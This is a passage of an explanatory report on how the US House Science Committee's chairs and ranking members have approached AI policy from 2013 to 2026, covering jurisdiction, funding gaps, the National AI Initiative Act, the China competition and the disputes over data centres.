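# How the leaders of the US House Science Committee have approached AI, 2013–2026

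## What the committee controls and who has led it since 2013

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology writes US law on civilian federal research, from space probes and weather forecasting to computer science. It dates from January 1959, when Congress was reacting to the Soviet Sputnik satellites. The committee became involved in artificial intelligence through the agencies it oversees, some of which had funded AI research for decades before the subject drew much political attention.

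Like every House committee, the Science Committee has two leaders. The chair, from the majority party, decides what the committee holds hearings on and which bills go to markup, where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full House. The ranking member, from the minority party, can introduce bills, write letters and invite some witnesses, but cannot put a bill on the agenda. Five people have held these posts since 2013: Republicans Lamar Smith, Frank Lucas and Brian Babin, and Democrats Eddie Bernice Johnson and Zoe Lofgren.

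### Jurisdiction and its limits

The encyclopedia entry *United States House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* lists four agencies that are wholly within the committee's jurisdiction: NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). All but NASA are central to AI policy. NSF funds much of the research at US universities, including AI research. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards, most of which are voluntary for companies. OSTP, the president's science staff, coordinates the other agencies' work. Michael Kratsios has led it since 2025.

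The committee also has authority over research and development at the Department of Energy and several other departments, but not over their other work. The Energy Department's national laboratories have some of the fastest supercomputers in the world, so the committee has a say in the government's computing power.

These bodies fund research, take measurements and give advice. Other House committees hold the powers that bear directly on AI companies. Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection and most regulation of commerce, Judiciary handles copyright and antitrust, Foreign Affairs handles export controls on chips, and Armed Services handles weapons. The Speaker can send one bill to several committees, but a bill to license AI developers, or to make them liable for harm, would be handled mostly outside the Science Committee.

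The Senate Commerce Committee oversees NSF, NIST and OSTP, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and also handles consumer protection. Its leaders in the 2025–26 Congress, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell, could therefore put research funding and rules for companies into one bill without entering another committee's jurisdiction, which no leader of the House Science Committee can do.

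A member who wants a bill to stay in the committee, where that member has influence, drafts it around NSF, NIST or OSTP. Such a bill might fund research or training, call for a standard, or commission a study. A record full of research grants and voluntary standards is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that any of the five leaders opposes binding rules, because it may only reflect the limits of the committee's jurisdiction.

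The same limits probably help explain the committee's reputation for bipartisanship, since members of both parties have universities and laboratories in their districts and can agree on funding those more easily than on whom to regulate. Axios, in *Babin wins House Science gavel* (2024), wrote that the committee's leaders "have long prided themselves on the bipartisan nature of the committee". Lofgren wrote that "Science should not be partisan" in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement on Being Selected to Continue Leading Science Committee*, after her party chose her to stay on as ranking member for 2025–26.

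### What a law promises and what Congress pays

The committee also cannot fund the programmes it authorizes. Its authorizations are laws that set up a programme, set rules for how an agency runs it and cap spending on it. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that the House and Senate appropriations committees write, normally every year.

Congress can appropriate far less than it authorizes. In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, best known for its subsidies to semiconductor factories. Its research half, much of which came out of the Science Committee, authorized about $81 billion for NSF over five years, with the ceiling rising each year. For fiscal 2024 the ceiling was about $15.6 billion, and Biden requested $11.3 billion. But Congress had agreed in the June 2023 debt-limit deal to cap most annual spending, and the appropriators had to fit NSF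 under that cap along with everything else in their bill. In March 2024, five months into the fiscal year, they gave it $9.06 billion.

| NSF, fiscal 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act | about $15.6 billion |
| Requested by the president | $11.3 billion |
| Appropriated by Congress | $9.06 billion |

NSF therefore received around 58 per cent of the authorized sum, a shortfall of about $6.6 billion. Its funding fell roughly 8 per cent from the year before, although the Act had authorized a steep increase.

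An agency can usually carry out an authorization that requires little money, such as an instruction to write a standard or convene an advisory panel, with the staff it has. But it can double its research grants only if appropriators provide the money. When a Science Committee leader claims credit for investing billions in AI research, the figure is often the amount authorized, and the agencies may have received less.

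### The leaders, Congress by Congress

A Congress lasts two years, and each party picks its committee leaders anew at the start of one.

| Congress | Years | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113th | 2013–14 | Lamar Smith (R, Texas) | Eddie Bernice Johnson (D, Texas) |
| 114th | 2015–16 | Lamar Smith | Eddie Bernice Johnson |
| 115th | 2017–18 | Lamar Smith | Eddie Bernice Johnson |
| 116th | 2019–20 | Eddie Bernice Johnson | Frank Lucas (R, Oklahoma) |
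| 117th | 2021–22 | Eddie Bernice Johnson | Frank Lucas |
| 118th | 2023–24 | Frank Lucas | Zoe Lofgren (D, California) |
| 119th | 2025–26 | Brian Babin (R, Texas) | Zoe Lofgren |

Control of the House has changed hands twice since 2013, in January 2019 and January 2023. After the first change, the Democrats gave all five subcommittee chairs to members who had just joined the committee, Thomas (2019) reported in *House Science Committee Debuts New Leadership*. The second change was smoother. Three months into the new Congress, Thomas reported that Lucas was calling for sustained bipartisanship after the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act, and that Lofgren agreed.

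Lucas then chaired the committee for only one term, 2023–24. House Republicans limit a member to three consecutive terms as the party's leader on a committee, including terms as ranking member, and Lucas had already served two as ranking member while Johnson was chair. The party waived the rule for the chair of the Transportation Committee at the end of 2024, but Lucas left the post. *119th Congress*, from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), gives the term limit as the reason Babin replaced Lucas and notes that Babin had previously chaired the subcommittee on space. Smith had reached the same limit in 2018 and retired from Congress that year.

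Democrats have no equivalent rule. Johnson led them on the committee from 2011 until she left Congress in January 2023. A Republican can lead for at most six years, including any spent in the minority, while a Democrat can stay on as leader until the party regains the majority.

### The succession after November 2026

Lofgren's party, the Democrats, won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026. The next morning, Marcia Smith (2026) reported in *“Blue Tsunami” Puts Democrats in Control of House and Senate Next Year* that the Associated Press projected at least 228 Democratic seats in the House, where 218 make a majority. The 120th Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

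Lofgren declared her candidacy for the chair that same morning. Two weeks before the vote, *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee* (Daniel, 2026) had described her as "poised to become chair" if the Democrats won, and quoted her complaint that the administration had "really taken a sledgehammer to the foundation of science research and innovation".

*Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026), published by the committee's Democrats, mentions AI briefly. Lofgren first promises to "put a stop to Trump's politicization of science", then turns to oversight of the administration and the repair of the science agencies. AI comes later, in a passage that also covers quantum computing and fusion energy, and gets one sentence of its own: "We need to build responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation." She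 names no bill or agency. Her call for regulations is notable because most regulation of AI companies lies outside the committee she hopes to lead. As chair, she could shape the research and standards that such rules would rest on and press other committees for the rest.

Investigations are likely to come sooner. On 12 November Lofgren told agencies, companies and individuals involved in the committee's oversight to keep all their records (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight*, 2026). A ranking member can only request documents, whereas a committee majority can subpoena them, so her warning makes most sense if she expects to have that power within weeks. CBS News also predicted an oversight clash with the administration in *Democrats, retaking House majority, aim to derail Trump's agenda* (2026).

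The Democrats had not announced a choice of chair by early December. Their Steering and Policy Committee recommends candidates, and the whole caucus then votes. On 2 December the party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was still filling that panel's top posts, according to *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee* (Office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, 2026). Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, is the clear favourite.

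The Republicans had not announced their next ranking member either. The term limit would allow Babin to continue, since he has used one of his three terms. A Republican steering committee picks the member, and the full party conference confirms the choice. Axios called the confirmation "largely a formality" when Babin first won the post.

Babin remains chair and controls the committee's agenda until 3 January. On 1 December the research and technology subcommittee held a hearing on AI. Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the subcommittee's chair. The majority chose the hearing's title, which the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) gives as "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery".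 Bills that have not become law by the end of the Congress lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next one. In early November, Marcia Smith reported that the House was scheduled to finish on 17 December.

### The National AI Initiative Act

One law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, gives the two parties a common starting point. Johnson, then chair, and Lucas, then ranking member, introduced it on 12 March 2020 with two other members from each party. Johnson wanted, among other things, to build public trust into federal AI research from the start. Lucas could support it as a plan for keeping the United States ahead. The act did not regulate companies, so neither had to compromise on regulation.

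In July 2020 the House attached the AI bill, which never passed on its own, to the annual defence authorization bill. The defence bill is far more likely to become law than almost any other; Marcia Smith notes that Congress has enacted one every year since 1961. Negotiators from the two chambers kept the AI text in the final version. President Trump vetoed the defence bill in December for reasons unrelated to AI, including the legal protection of internet platforms and the renaming of military bases. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, and the bill became law, with the AI text in it, on 1 January 2021.

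The committee's work often passes as part of a larger bill, but this route is unreliable. The CREATE AI Act, a later bill to give researchers shared access to computing power and data, also needed to be attached to a larger bill at the end of 2024 but was not, Axios reported.

The Act assigns duties to each of the committee's main agencies. In the White House, OSTP must run a National AI Initiative Office, and an interagency committee must write and update a strategic plan for federal AI research. The Commerce Department must set up an outside advisory committee to report to the president and Congress. NSF must fund AI research and education, including work on AI's social effects, and may fund research institutes that bring together universities and other partners. The Act also required NSF and OSTP to convene a task force on a national AI research resource, an idea later taken up in the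 CREATE AI Act. The Energy Department has its own research programme.

NIST's part has mattered most for AI safety. The Act directs the agency to support measurement and standards for "trustworthy" AI, and to develop within two years a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems. Congress told NIST to provide common definitions for qualities such as safety, robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability, along with methods for assessing them, but barred it from requiring anyone to use a particular product.

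NIST published the result, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. It sorts the work of an organisation that builds or uses AI under four headings. "Govern" covers who in the organisation is responsible and under what policies. "Map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them, which can include not deploying the system. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, so its influence depends on firms choosing to adopt it, or on customers, courts and other lawmakers treating its use as evidence of reasonable care. NIST set up the AI Safety Institute later in 2023 under an executive order from President Biden; no statute specifically authorised it.

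The Act authorized up to about $4.8 billion for NSF over fiscal years 2021 to 2025, $1.15 billion for the Energy Department and $391 million for NIST. As with the sums in the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress decided each year how much to actually provide. The authorizations expired in September 2025, but the agencies' duties under the Act did not end then, so NIST must still keep its framework current whether or not Congress renews the funding.

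## The Republican chairs' case: American leadership first

Lamar Smith, Frank Lucas and Brian Babin have presented AI mainly as a contest between countries, with China as the chief rival. Lucas and Babin have argued that the country leading in AI gains economic and military power from it, that China is closing the gap, and that the United States can stay ahead by funding research and regulating companies lightly. Smith made much of the same argument, but he retired before ChatGPT existed, and his main statement on AI does not discuss regulation.

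### Why leading would matter

Lucas put the case for leadership most strongly at a hearing on 22 June 2023, the record of which was published as the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said the country ahead in commercial and military uses of AI would have "a decisive advantage" in economic and geopolitical competition. His evidence was the war in Ukraine, where armies were already using autonomous drones, faked images and audio, and rapid analysis of satellite pictures.

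Babin worries more about whose technology other people use. In The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that a leading China could "set the rules of the road" for the systems behind the economy, infrastructure and the military, and would build censorship and surveillance into them. On this view, a country with the best models could still lose if everyone else adopted its rival's.

Neither chair said how large a lead has to be before it becomes decisive. Ukraine shows that AI is useful in war, but both sides there use it, and a small edge has not decided the war. The size of the lead needed matters a good deal for policy, because every delay for testing is dangerous if being a few months ahead is enough to win, while a few months of testing would do little harm if the advantage builds up slowly.

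### Smith: spending figures and quantum computing

Smith's record on AI is thin, and his main statement comes from a joint hearing that two subcommittees held on 26 June 2018. The hearing covered narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could handle many. The witnesses included Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief technology officer at the time, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who presided, thought AGI was "decades away". But according to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she also asked whether people might one day lose control of machines they had made.

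Smith did not take up the question. Smith (2018), in *Statement by Chairman Lamar Smith*, spent about half of a short speech on quantum computing, because the committee was due to mark up a quantum research bill the next day. On AI, he mentioned its uses in cybersecurity, farming and self-driving cars, and then compared budgets:

| Spender | Amount Smith cited | Period |
|---|---|---|
| China, AI | $7 billion ("by some accounts") | through 2030 |
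| European Union, AI, public and private | $24 billion | 2018 to 2020 |
| US Defense Department, unclassified AI | $600 million | 2016 alone |

He added Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will "rule the world".

Smith's comparison does not support his point because the periods differ so much. Spread over the twelve years to 2030, China's $7 billion comes to a little under $600 million a year, about what the Pentagon alone had spent in 2016. His remedies were modest: the quantum bill, which he expected to help AI as well, and a second bill telling NIST to continue its AI work. Even the language of a race was used mainly for quantum computing. An article on his office's website described a race with China and Europe over "the power of quantum science".

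### Lucas: safety as part of the lead

Five years later, Lucas argued that China was catching up, citing a Stanford University ranking of universities by the number of AI papers they published. Nine of the top ten were in China, and the only American one, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came tenth. Chinese papers also received nearly the same percentage of citations as American ones, and Lucas took this to mean that the gap in quality was shrinking too.

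The ranking measures volume, and the citation figure is less alarming than Lucas made it sound. If China publishes many more papers than the United States but receives about the same share of citations, the average Chinese paper gets fewer citations than the average American one. A ranking of universities also leaves out companies, including the one that built ChatGPT, the only AI system he named. Lucas said the most sophisticated research was still American, and he did not claim that China was ahead. The ranking does support the view that China has a very large supply of AI researchers, which fits his call for more research money and training.

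Lucas then argued that AI could progress without reducing "safety, security, fairness, or transparency". He called these values central to competitiveness and national security. He did not explain the link, but plausibly businesses and armies will adopt systems sooner if they can trust them. He said the committee had understood this when it wrote the National AI Initiative Act. He wanted to build on that law with technical standards for trustworthy AI and research on ways to reduce risk, such as software that detects AI-generated media.

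These measures hardly test his claim, because they give developers better tools without requiring anything of them. Safety and speed conflict when a precaution takes time or money that a company would rather not spend, such as when it must delay releasing a model until outsiders have tested it. In his 2023 statement, Lucas called for "proper safeguards without overregulation", which leaves open whether he would have accepted such a requirement.

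Lucas said the United States should not try to copy China, which was spending billions on AI through state investment funds, picking "national AI champions" and giving start-ups tax breaks. In his view, the federal government's role was to fund research, train workers and set safeguards, while companies, universities and open-source developers helped to shape the technology.

### Babin: speed, power and fewer barriers

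Babin has aligned the committee's case closely with President Trump's. When the administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, he welcomed it in a committee statement, praised its plans for "streamlining regulations" and strengthening AI infrastructure, and urged Congress to act "without delay".

Babin set out his own position in January 2026, when OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, testified on the plan. In the text that the House Science Committee Republicans released, Babin listed threats from the Chinese Communist Party: research espionage, cyberattacks that use AI, and the collection of Americans' sensitive data. He wanted researchers to have more access to advanced computers, including those at the Energy Department's laboratories. He also wanted NIST to keep writing "non-regulatory standards" and evaluating AI models independently.

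Babin favours testing AI systems, provided it stays voluntary, but he gives a narrower reason for it than Lucas did. He presented the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST body that tests advanced models, as part of the country's defence against foreign threats. Fairness and transparency, two of the four values Lucas had named, appear in neither the January statement nor the February article.

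That article begins its case with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a powerful model on the day of Trump's second inauguration. Its app topped the US download rankings within days. Babin wrote that the company had reportedly used stolen American research and advanced chips that were supposed to be off limits to Chinese firms, and he concluded that Congress should "remove unnecessary barriers" to American developers. The example does not support that conclusion very well. If the reports were right, research security and export controls had failed, and lighter rules for American companies would not have prevented either failure.

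He did not say which barriers he meant. That same month he and Jay Obernolte, the research subcommittee's chair, asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, for a comprehensive review of federal and state AI rules. In their letter, as quoted by the House Science Committee Republicans, they wrote that AI could "both improve and disrupt society". The committee acted on Babin's concern about who writes the rules of the road in July 2026, when it approved by voice vote the USA Act, a bill to strengthen the American role in setting international technical standards for AI.

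He has been most specific about physical barriers. AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which need land, electricity and usually local permission. On 24 February 2026 the investigations and oversight subcommittee was due to examine how "lengthy timelines, expanding compliance requirements, and approval uncertainty" slow their construction. Babin said beforehand that AI "cannot advance without reliable, abundant energy". But states and localities largely control permitting, as Davidson (2026) pointed out in *House Science Committee takes on data center permitting*, so the committee could publicise the delays but do little about them. It has more influence over energy research. In July it approved a bill to reduce the financial risk of new geothermal projects, and in September its energy subcommittee held a hearing on advanced nuclear reactors, which the subcommittee's chair,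 Randy Weber, said could help to power data centres.

### The letters on foreign funding

Many people oppose having a data centre near them, and in September 2026 Babin began asking whether foreigners were behind some of that opposition. On 10 September he and Rich McCormick, the Georgia Republican who chairs the investigations subcommittee, wrote to NSF and four campaign groups: Indivisible Project, the Sierra Club, 350.org and Oil Change International. The House Science Committee Republicans (2026) published the letters with a summary.

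The chairmen asked the groups for documents on their foreign donors and on their work against AI and data centres. They also asked for any legal analysis of whether the groups had to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work in the United States at the request or direction of a foreign government, organisation or individual. Taking a grant from a foreign donor does not by itself make a group a foreign agent. The request closest to the committee's ordinary work was for a briefing from NSF on how it guards the AI and energy research it funds against the influence of foreign-affiliated groups.

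They cited two estimates of foreign funding. The American Energy Institute, a Texas nonprofit, reported in April 2026 that 12 organisations opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. Americans for Public Trust, a self-described watchdog, reported in 2025 that five foreign charities had given nearly $2 billion to American groups working on energy and climate.

The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* broke the $39 million down by donor. About $25 million of it went to the four groups that Babin and McCormick wrote to.

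| Group | Foreign funding | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| 350.org | about $9.5 million | Oak, KR and Quadrature Climate foundations |
| Indivisible Project | about $7.5 million | Hansjörg Wyss |
| Oil Change International | about $5.9 million | Oak and KR foundations |
| Sierra Club | about $2.1 million | Hansjörg Wyss |

Every donor the Free Beacon listed is European. Wyss is a Swiss billionaire, and the foundations are British or Danish. The listed gifts add up to roughly the whole $39 million, which covers everything the groups received from these donors, whatever the money was for. All four groups signed a letter in December 2025 calling for a national moratorium on new data centres. But Wyss's foundation told the Free Beacon that it "was not involved" in that letter and that its grants were "unrelated" to it. The groups did not answer the Free Beacon's questions and do not appear to have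 replied publicly to Babin and McCormick.

The $2 billion figure is even weaker evidence about data centres. Jason Isaac, who founded the American Energy Institute, named the five charities in the Washington Examiner's *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China* (2026). Three of them are the foundations in the table, and by the Free Beacon's figures they gave 350.org and Oil Change International about $15 million, less than 1 per cent of the $2 billion.

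Isaac's institute has a stake in the argument. Its sister trade association consists mainly of fossil-fuel companies, according to *American Energy Institute (AEI)*, a profile by DeSmog, a website critical of the fossil-fuel industry. Those companies stand to sell more gas if data centres use more electricity. That is a reason to check the institute's figures, which others can do because the institute took them from tax filings, annual reports and grant databases, as Columbia Gorge News reported.

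China seems to be trying to make use of the dispute over American data centres, but nothing the chairmen cited traces Chinese money to any of the four groups. On 28 August the social media company X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected fake Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). X called the argument over data centres "a legitimate debate" that these accounts could manipulate (TechSpot, 2026, *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears*). Babin and McCormick also cited a June OpenAI report on influence operations linked to China, and the Free Beacon found Chinese state media running stories on American data centres and rising electricity bills.

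The opposition also looks too broad for a few foreign donors to have produced. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Data center hate is snowballing* that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, across 49 states. In one poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres near their homes. Some of the resistance comes from Republicans, who were behind a bill in South Carolina to restrict tax breaks for data centres. Experts told Rogelberg that the opposition was organic and that they saw little evidence of Chinese interference.

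Babin was not the first Republican chair to make the connection, and he was more careful than some. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, claimed in June 2026 that there was "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were partly responsible for the opposition. Babin and McCormick said only that they wanted to know whether foreign funding or coordination was shaping the debate. Lucas had a similar suspicion about climate policy, and in January 2024 he and two other Republican chairs asked Energy Foundation China about its grants to American organisations, according to *Rep. Lucas and others launch probe of Chinese influence* (OK Energy Today, 2024). That inquiry at least started from a funder with a connection to China. Babin's inquiry has little time left, because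 the Democrats won the House in November and will take over the committee in January.

### Do cuts to science help China?

Lofgren accepts that American leadership matters and that China is a serious competitor. She mainly objects that the administration Babin supports is weakening the research that America's lead depends on. She and Babin argued about this on 22 July 2026, when Kratsios returned to testify on the president's research budget for fiscal 2027.

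In his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee Republicans, Babin said Washington had too often judged success by how much it spent rather than by whether the money produced results. He did not defend any particular level of funding, but said the new budget concentrated on the technologies that would matter most, including AI. He cited Stanford's AI Index, which put private investment in American AI companies at nearly $286 billion in the previous year, more than 23 times China's. Yet Chinese models, he said, trailed American ones by "only a few points" on leading tests.

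If the United States leads by only a few points with 23 times as much private investment, then private investment is a poor guide to who is ahead. The investment gap is probably somewhat misleading, because it leaves out the Chinese state's own spending, which Babin said was considerable. Either way, the comparison gives no reason to think that the United States can safely manage with less public research.

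In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities*, Lofgren (2026) proposed renaming the hearing "Unleashing the Golden Age of Science in the People's Republic of China". She cited the Association of American Universities, which reported that major research universities accepted 15 per cent fewer PhD applicants for autumn 2026 than for the year before, with admissions down 17 per cent for international students and 13 per cent for Americans. She said China was meanwhile raising its spending on science and recruiting researchers away from the United States.

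She also said that the president had asked for a $3 billion cut to NSF in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, and that Congress had refused. Her details are doubtful, since President Biden made the 2025 request, and Trump's 2026 request of about $3.9 billion, less than half of NSF's existing budget, was a cut of more than $3 billion. But she was right that Congress refused. In January 2026 it gave NSF about $8.75 billion, not far below the $9.06 billion the agency had received for 2024.

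Congress rejected the cut and kept the budget close to its old level, but Lofgren said the money was not reaching researchers. She said agencies were cancelling grants midway and delaying awards they had already decided to make. She also cited reports that the administration was holding back up to 30 per cent of NSF research divisions' funds for its own priorities, which she called illegal. If those reports are right, NSF's researchers have lost a good part of the money Congress voted for them.

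Babin's answer, that results matter more than spending, is reasonable up to a point, because a smaller budget could in principle do more for AI if the money went to better projects. But he named no result by which to compare a smaller NSF with a larger one. In January he had counted the agency's AI research and its development of talent among the country's strengths, and it is hard to see how admitting fewer doctoral students adds to those strengths.

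Lofgren's evidence has gaps too. The admissions figures cover all of science and engineering, not AI specifically, and she did not show how much of the fall was due to federal cuts. Doctoral students take years to train, so admitting fewer this year will have little effect on the models that companies release in 2027. If the contest with China will be decided soon, as Babin's calls for speed suggest, the damage may come too late to change the result. But if it lasts for decades, as most rivalries between large countries do, the loss of researchers could matter more than any of the barriers he wants to remove.

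Some of Lofgren's arguments were similar to those in Lucas's 2023 speech. Lucas had wanted a research pipeline that began with fundamental science, and Lofgren said there would be no Silicon Valley without fundamental research. Lucas had also warned against copying China's use of state investment funds. Lofgren accused the administration of behaving "like a bunch of communists" by pressing companies to hand over shares in return for federal funding.

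## The Democratic leaders' case: public trust and public research

Eddie Bernice Johnson and Zoe Lofgren also wanted the United States to lead in AI, but they argued that leading means building systems the public has reason to trust. They therefore asked federal agencies to include ethics, bias and reliability in AI research, and to give universities computing power that only large companies can now afford.

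Some of the Democratic leaders' language is hard to tell apart from the Republicans'. In June 2023, Lucas claimed that AI could progress without any loss of safety or fairness, repeating almost word for word an article that Johnson had published in The Hill in September 2021. FedScoop's *US must lead in ethical application of AI* quoted Johnson's article. But Johnson had explained more fully than Lucas where in the work those values should enter.

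### Johnson: ethics from the start of research

Johnson first made the case as ranking member, at the June 2018 hearing where Smith compared national AI budgets. In *Ranking Member Johnson’s Opening Statement for Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2018), she asked the committee to help prevent algorithmic bias and bring more people into the field. She said progress in AI depended on the social and behavioural sciences as well as computing. She too described a contest, with the top spot "open for the taking".

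A year later, as chair, she held a full committee hearing on AI's societal and ethical implications. In *Chairwoman Johnson’s Opening Statement for AI Ethics Hearing*, Johnson (2019) said that some AI systems already discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements, by race in predicting crime, and by neighbourhood in offering commercial services. She explained that designers can build their own assumptions into a system without noticing, and that the system then learns from data with further biases, some of them unknown. These problems can also make systems inaccurate, as with medical systems that diagnose patients less well than clinicians do.

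This account explains why Johnson wanted ethics to be part of the research programme. If a fault comes from the choice of training data, a reviewer who sees only the finished product may miss it, and fixing it may mean training the system again. Johnson complained that President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI and his administration's research plan treated ethics as "an add-on", if they mentioned it at all. She said companies and governments had already published many ethical principles, and the hard work was turning them into action.

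In these statements she offered no evidence that distrust was slowing the use of AI, and people often use systems they have little reason to trust. But her case for studying bias holds without that evidence, because a system that hides job advertisements from women harms them even if nobody loses confidence in it.

The National AI Initiative Act was her chance to put the idea into law. In the House Science Committee Republicans' announcement of the bill, she called for more research and training, "all governed by principles of ethics, safety, security, fairness, and transparency". Many companies, industry associations and universities endorsed the bill, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020). The bill offered research money and standards but no regulation, so their support is not surprising.

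In September 2022, Johnson (2022) said in *Chairwoman Johnson Opening Statement for Hearing on Managing the Risks* that the Act had directed NSF to bring ethics into research and technology education from the earliest stages, and had set up fellowships in technology ethics for university staff. The CHIPS and Science Act directed NSF to require ethics statements in funding proposals so that researchers would consider how their work might affect society. Johnson argued that harmful bias had no purely technical solution because it came from the way people, organisations and software worked together.

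These measures have a narrow reach. An ethics statement makes an applicant think about consequences but does not require anyone to change the project, and a company that trains a model with its own money does not have to write one. Johnson's changes could affect companies only indirectly, through the researchers whom NSF trains and the voluntary framework that NIST was writing. In October 2022, OSTP published a broader set of principles, its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Johnson called it "a critical step" in a statement from House Science Committee Democrats, *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's* (2022), but the blueprint was guidance and bound no company. She left Congress three months later, just as ChatGPT was making AI a wide public concern.

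### Lofgren: computing power, and rules for how AI is used

Lofgren, whose district is in Silicon Valley, continued the Democratic leaders' argument for public research. At the committee's June 2023 hearing, she said a lack of computing power and training data was holding back everyone except large companies and the richest institutions. She presented this mainly as a threat to the supply of trained people and to long-term American leadership.

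Access to computing also matters for trust. A university group that cannot run large experiments has to study whatever companies choose to release, and may be unable to check companies' claims about their own models. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, a fellow California Democrat, made part of this connection in a letter to the speaker of California's state assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They listed the National AI Research Resource, NSF's pool of shared computers and data, among the federal efforts to support research on AI's risks.

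Republicans have readily agreed on this point. Jay Obernolte sponsors the CREATE AI Act, which would write the resource into law and open it to students and small businesses as well as researchers. The committee approved it in June 2026 in a package of ten AI bills, which House Science Committee Republicans describe in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

Lofgren's position on regulation shifted slightly during 2023. In June she said that regulating AI "may be necessary". By October, in *Ranking Member Lofgren Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management* (2023), she said it "will be necessary". Both times she added that any rules must leave room for innovation and keep the United States in the lead.

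In October Lofgren also said she preferred rules aimed at reducing the harm that AI does in use. Others wanted to control the technology itself, for instance by licensing developers. She suspected that rules should differ by context, as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends. A language model may do far more damage when it advises patients than when it drafts advertisements. She was also interested in requiring federal agencies and their contractors to manage the risks of the AI they use, but said this would first need mature standards and people trained to apply them.

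In January 2026, Lofgren criticized the Trump administration over harms that had already happened. Lofgren (2026) told Michael Kratsios of OSTP that she supported the AI Action Plan's goals of innovation, infrastructure and international security, but that the plan "only minimally addressed the risks of AI". About a week earlier, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had generated thousands of sexual images of people without their consent, including images of children. Other chatbots had encouraged users with mental health problems to kill themselves or others. She said the administration had not acted even on dangers the plan did cover, such as deepfakes. According to the transcript in Lima-Strong (2026), she also asked Kratsios whether federal agencies were still paying to use Grok, and he said he had no personal involvement in that decision.

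Lofgren made her fullest argument from trust a month later, about data centres. Babin wanted fewer delays in building them. Lofgren said in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on Data Center Permitting* (2026) that communities should first have basic facts about a project's electricity and water use, noise, air pollution and effect on energy prices. She warned the industry that its "social license to operate", meaning the public's tolerance of it, was "valuable and fragile", and that ignoring local effects would cause a backlash. The rapid growth in opposition groups early in 2026 fits her warning, although it does not show that better data would have won anyone over. The committee's June package included a bill for voluntary standards on measuring data centres' energy and water use, which would supply some of the information she asked for.

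### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

On 24 June 2026 Lofgren introduced a bill on when companies should tell users they are dealing with an AI system. It would direct NIST to run a pilot with companies, academics and civil society groups to find out where such notices help, what they should say and how often users should see them. NIST would then support voluntary standards and report to Congress within 180 days of the pilot's end. Lofgren said she wanted to avoid "one-size-fits-all labels that individuals ignore or misunderstand" (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Lofgren Introduces Legislation Aimed at Improving AI Labeling Practices*, 2026).

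Her office called this "critical AI safety legislation", but its own summary, *Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act* (2026), stresses that the bill would not require companies to label anything. Lofgren also put the pilot, in even weaker terms, into an amendment to a bill on detecting AI-generated content. Her bill, *Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act*, says that NIST's director "shall" set up the pilot, while her *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) says that the director "may".

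The bill is a sensible way to find out whether notices work, and a mandate would have gone beyond what the Science Committee usually handles. But the bill would do little about the harms she had described in January. The people who asked Grok for sexual images knew they were using an AI, and the users whom chatbots encouraged to kill themselves probably did too.

### Her case against SB 1047

Lofgren's reluctance to impose requirements on AI developers was clearest in August 2024, when California's legislature was about to pass SB 1047. The bill, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down an electricity grid, and to take reasonable steps against any such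 danger they found. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

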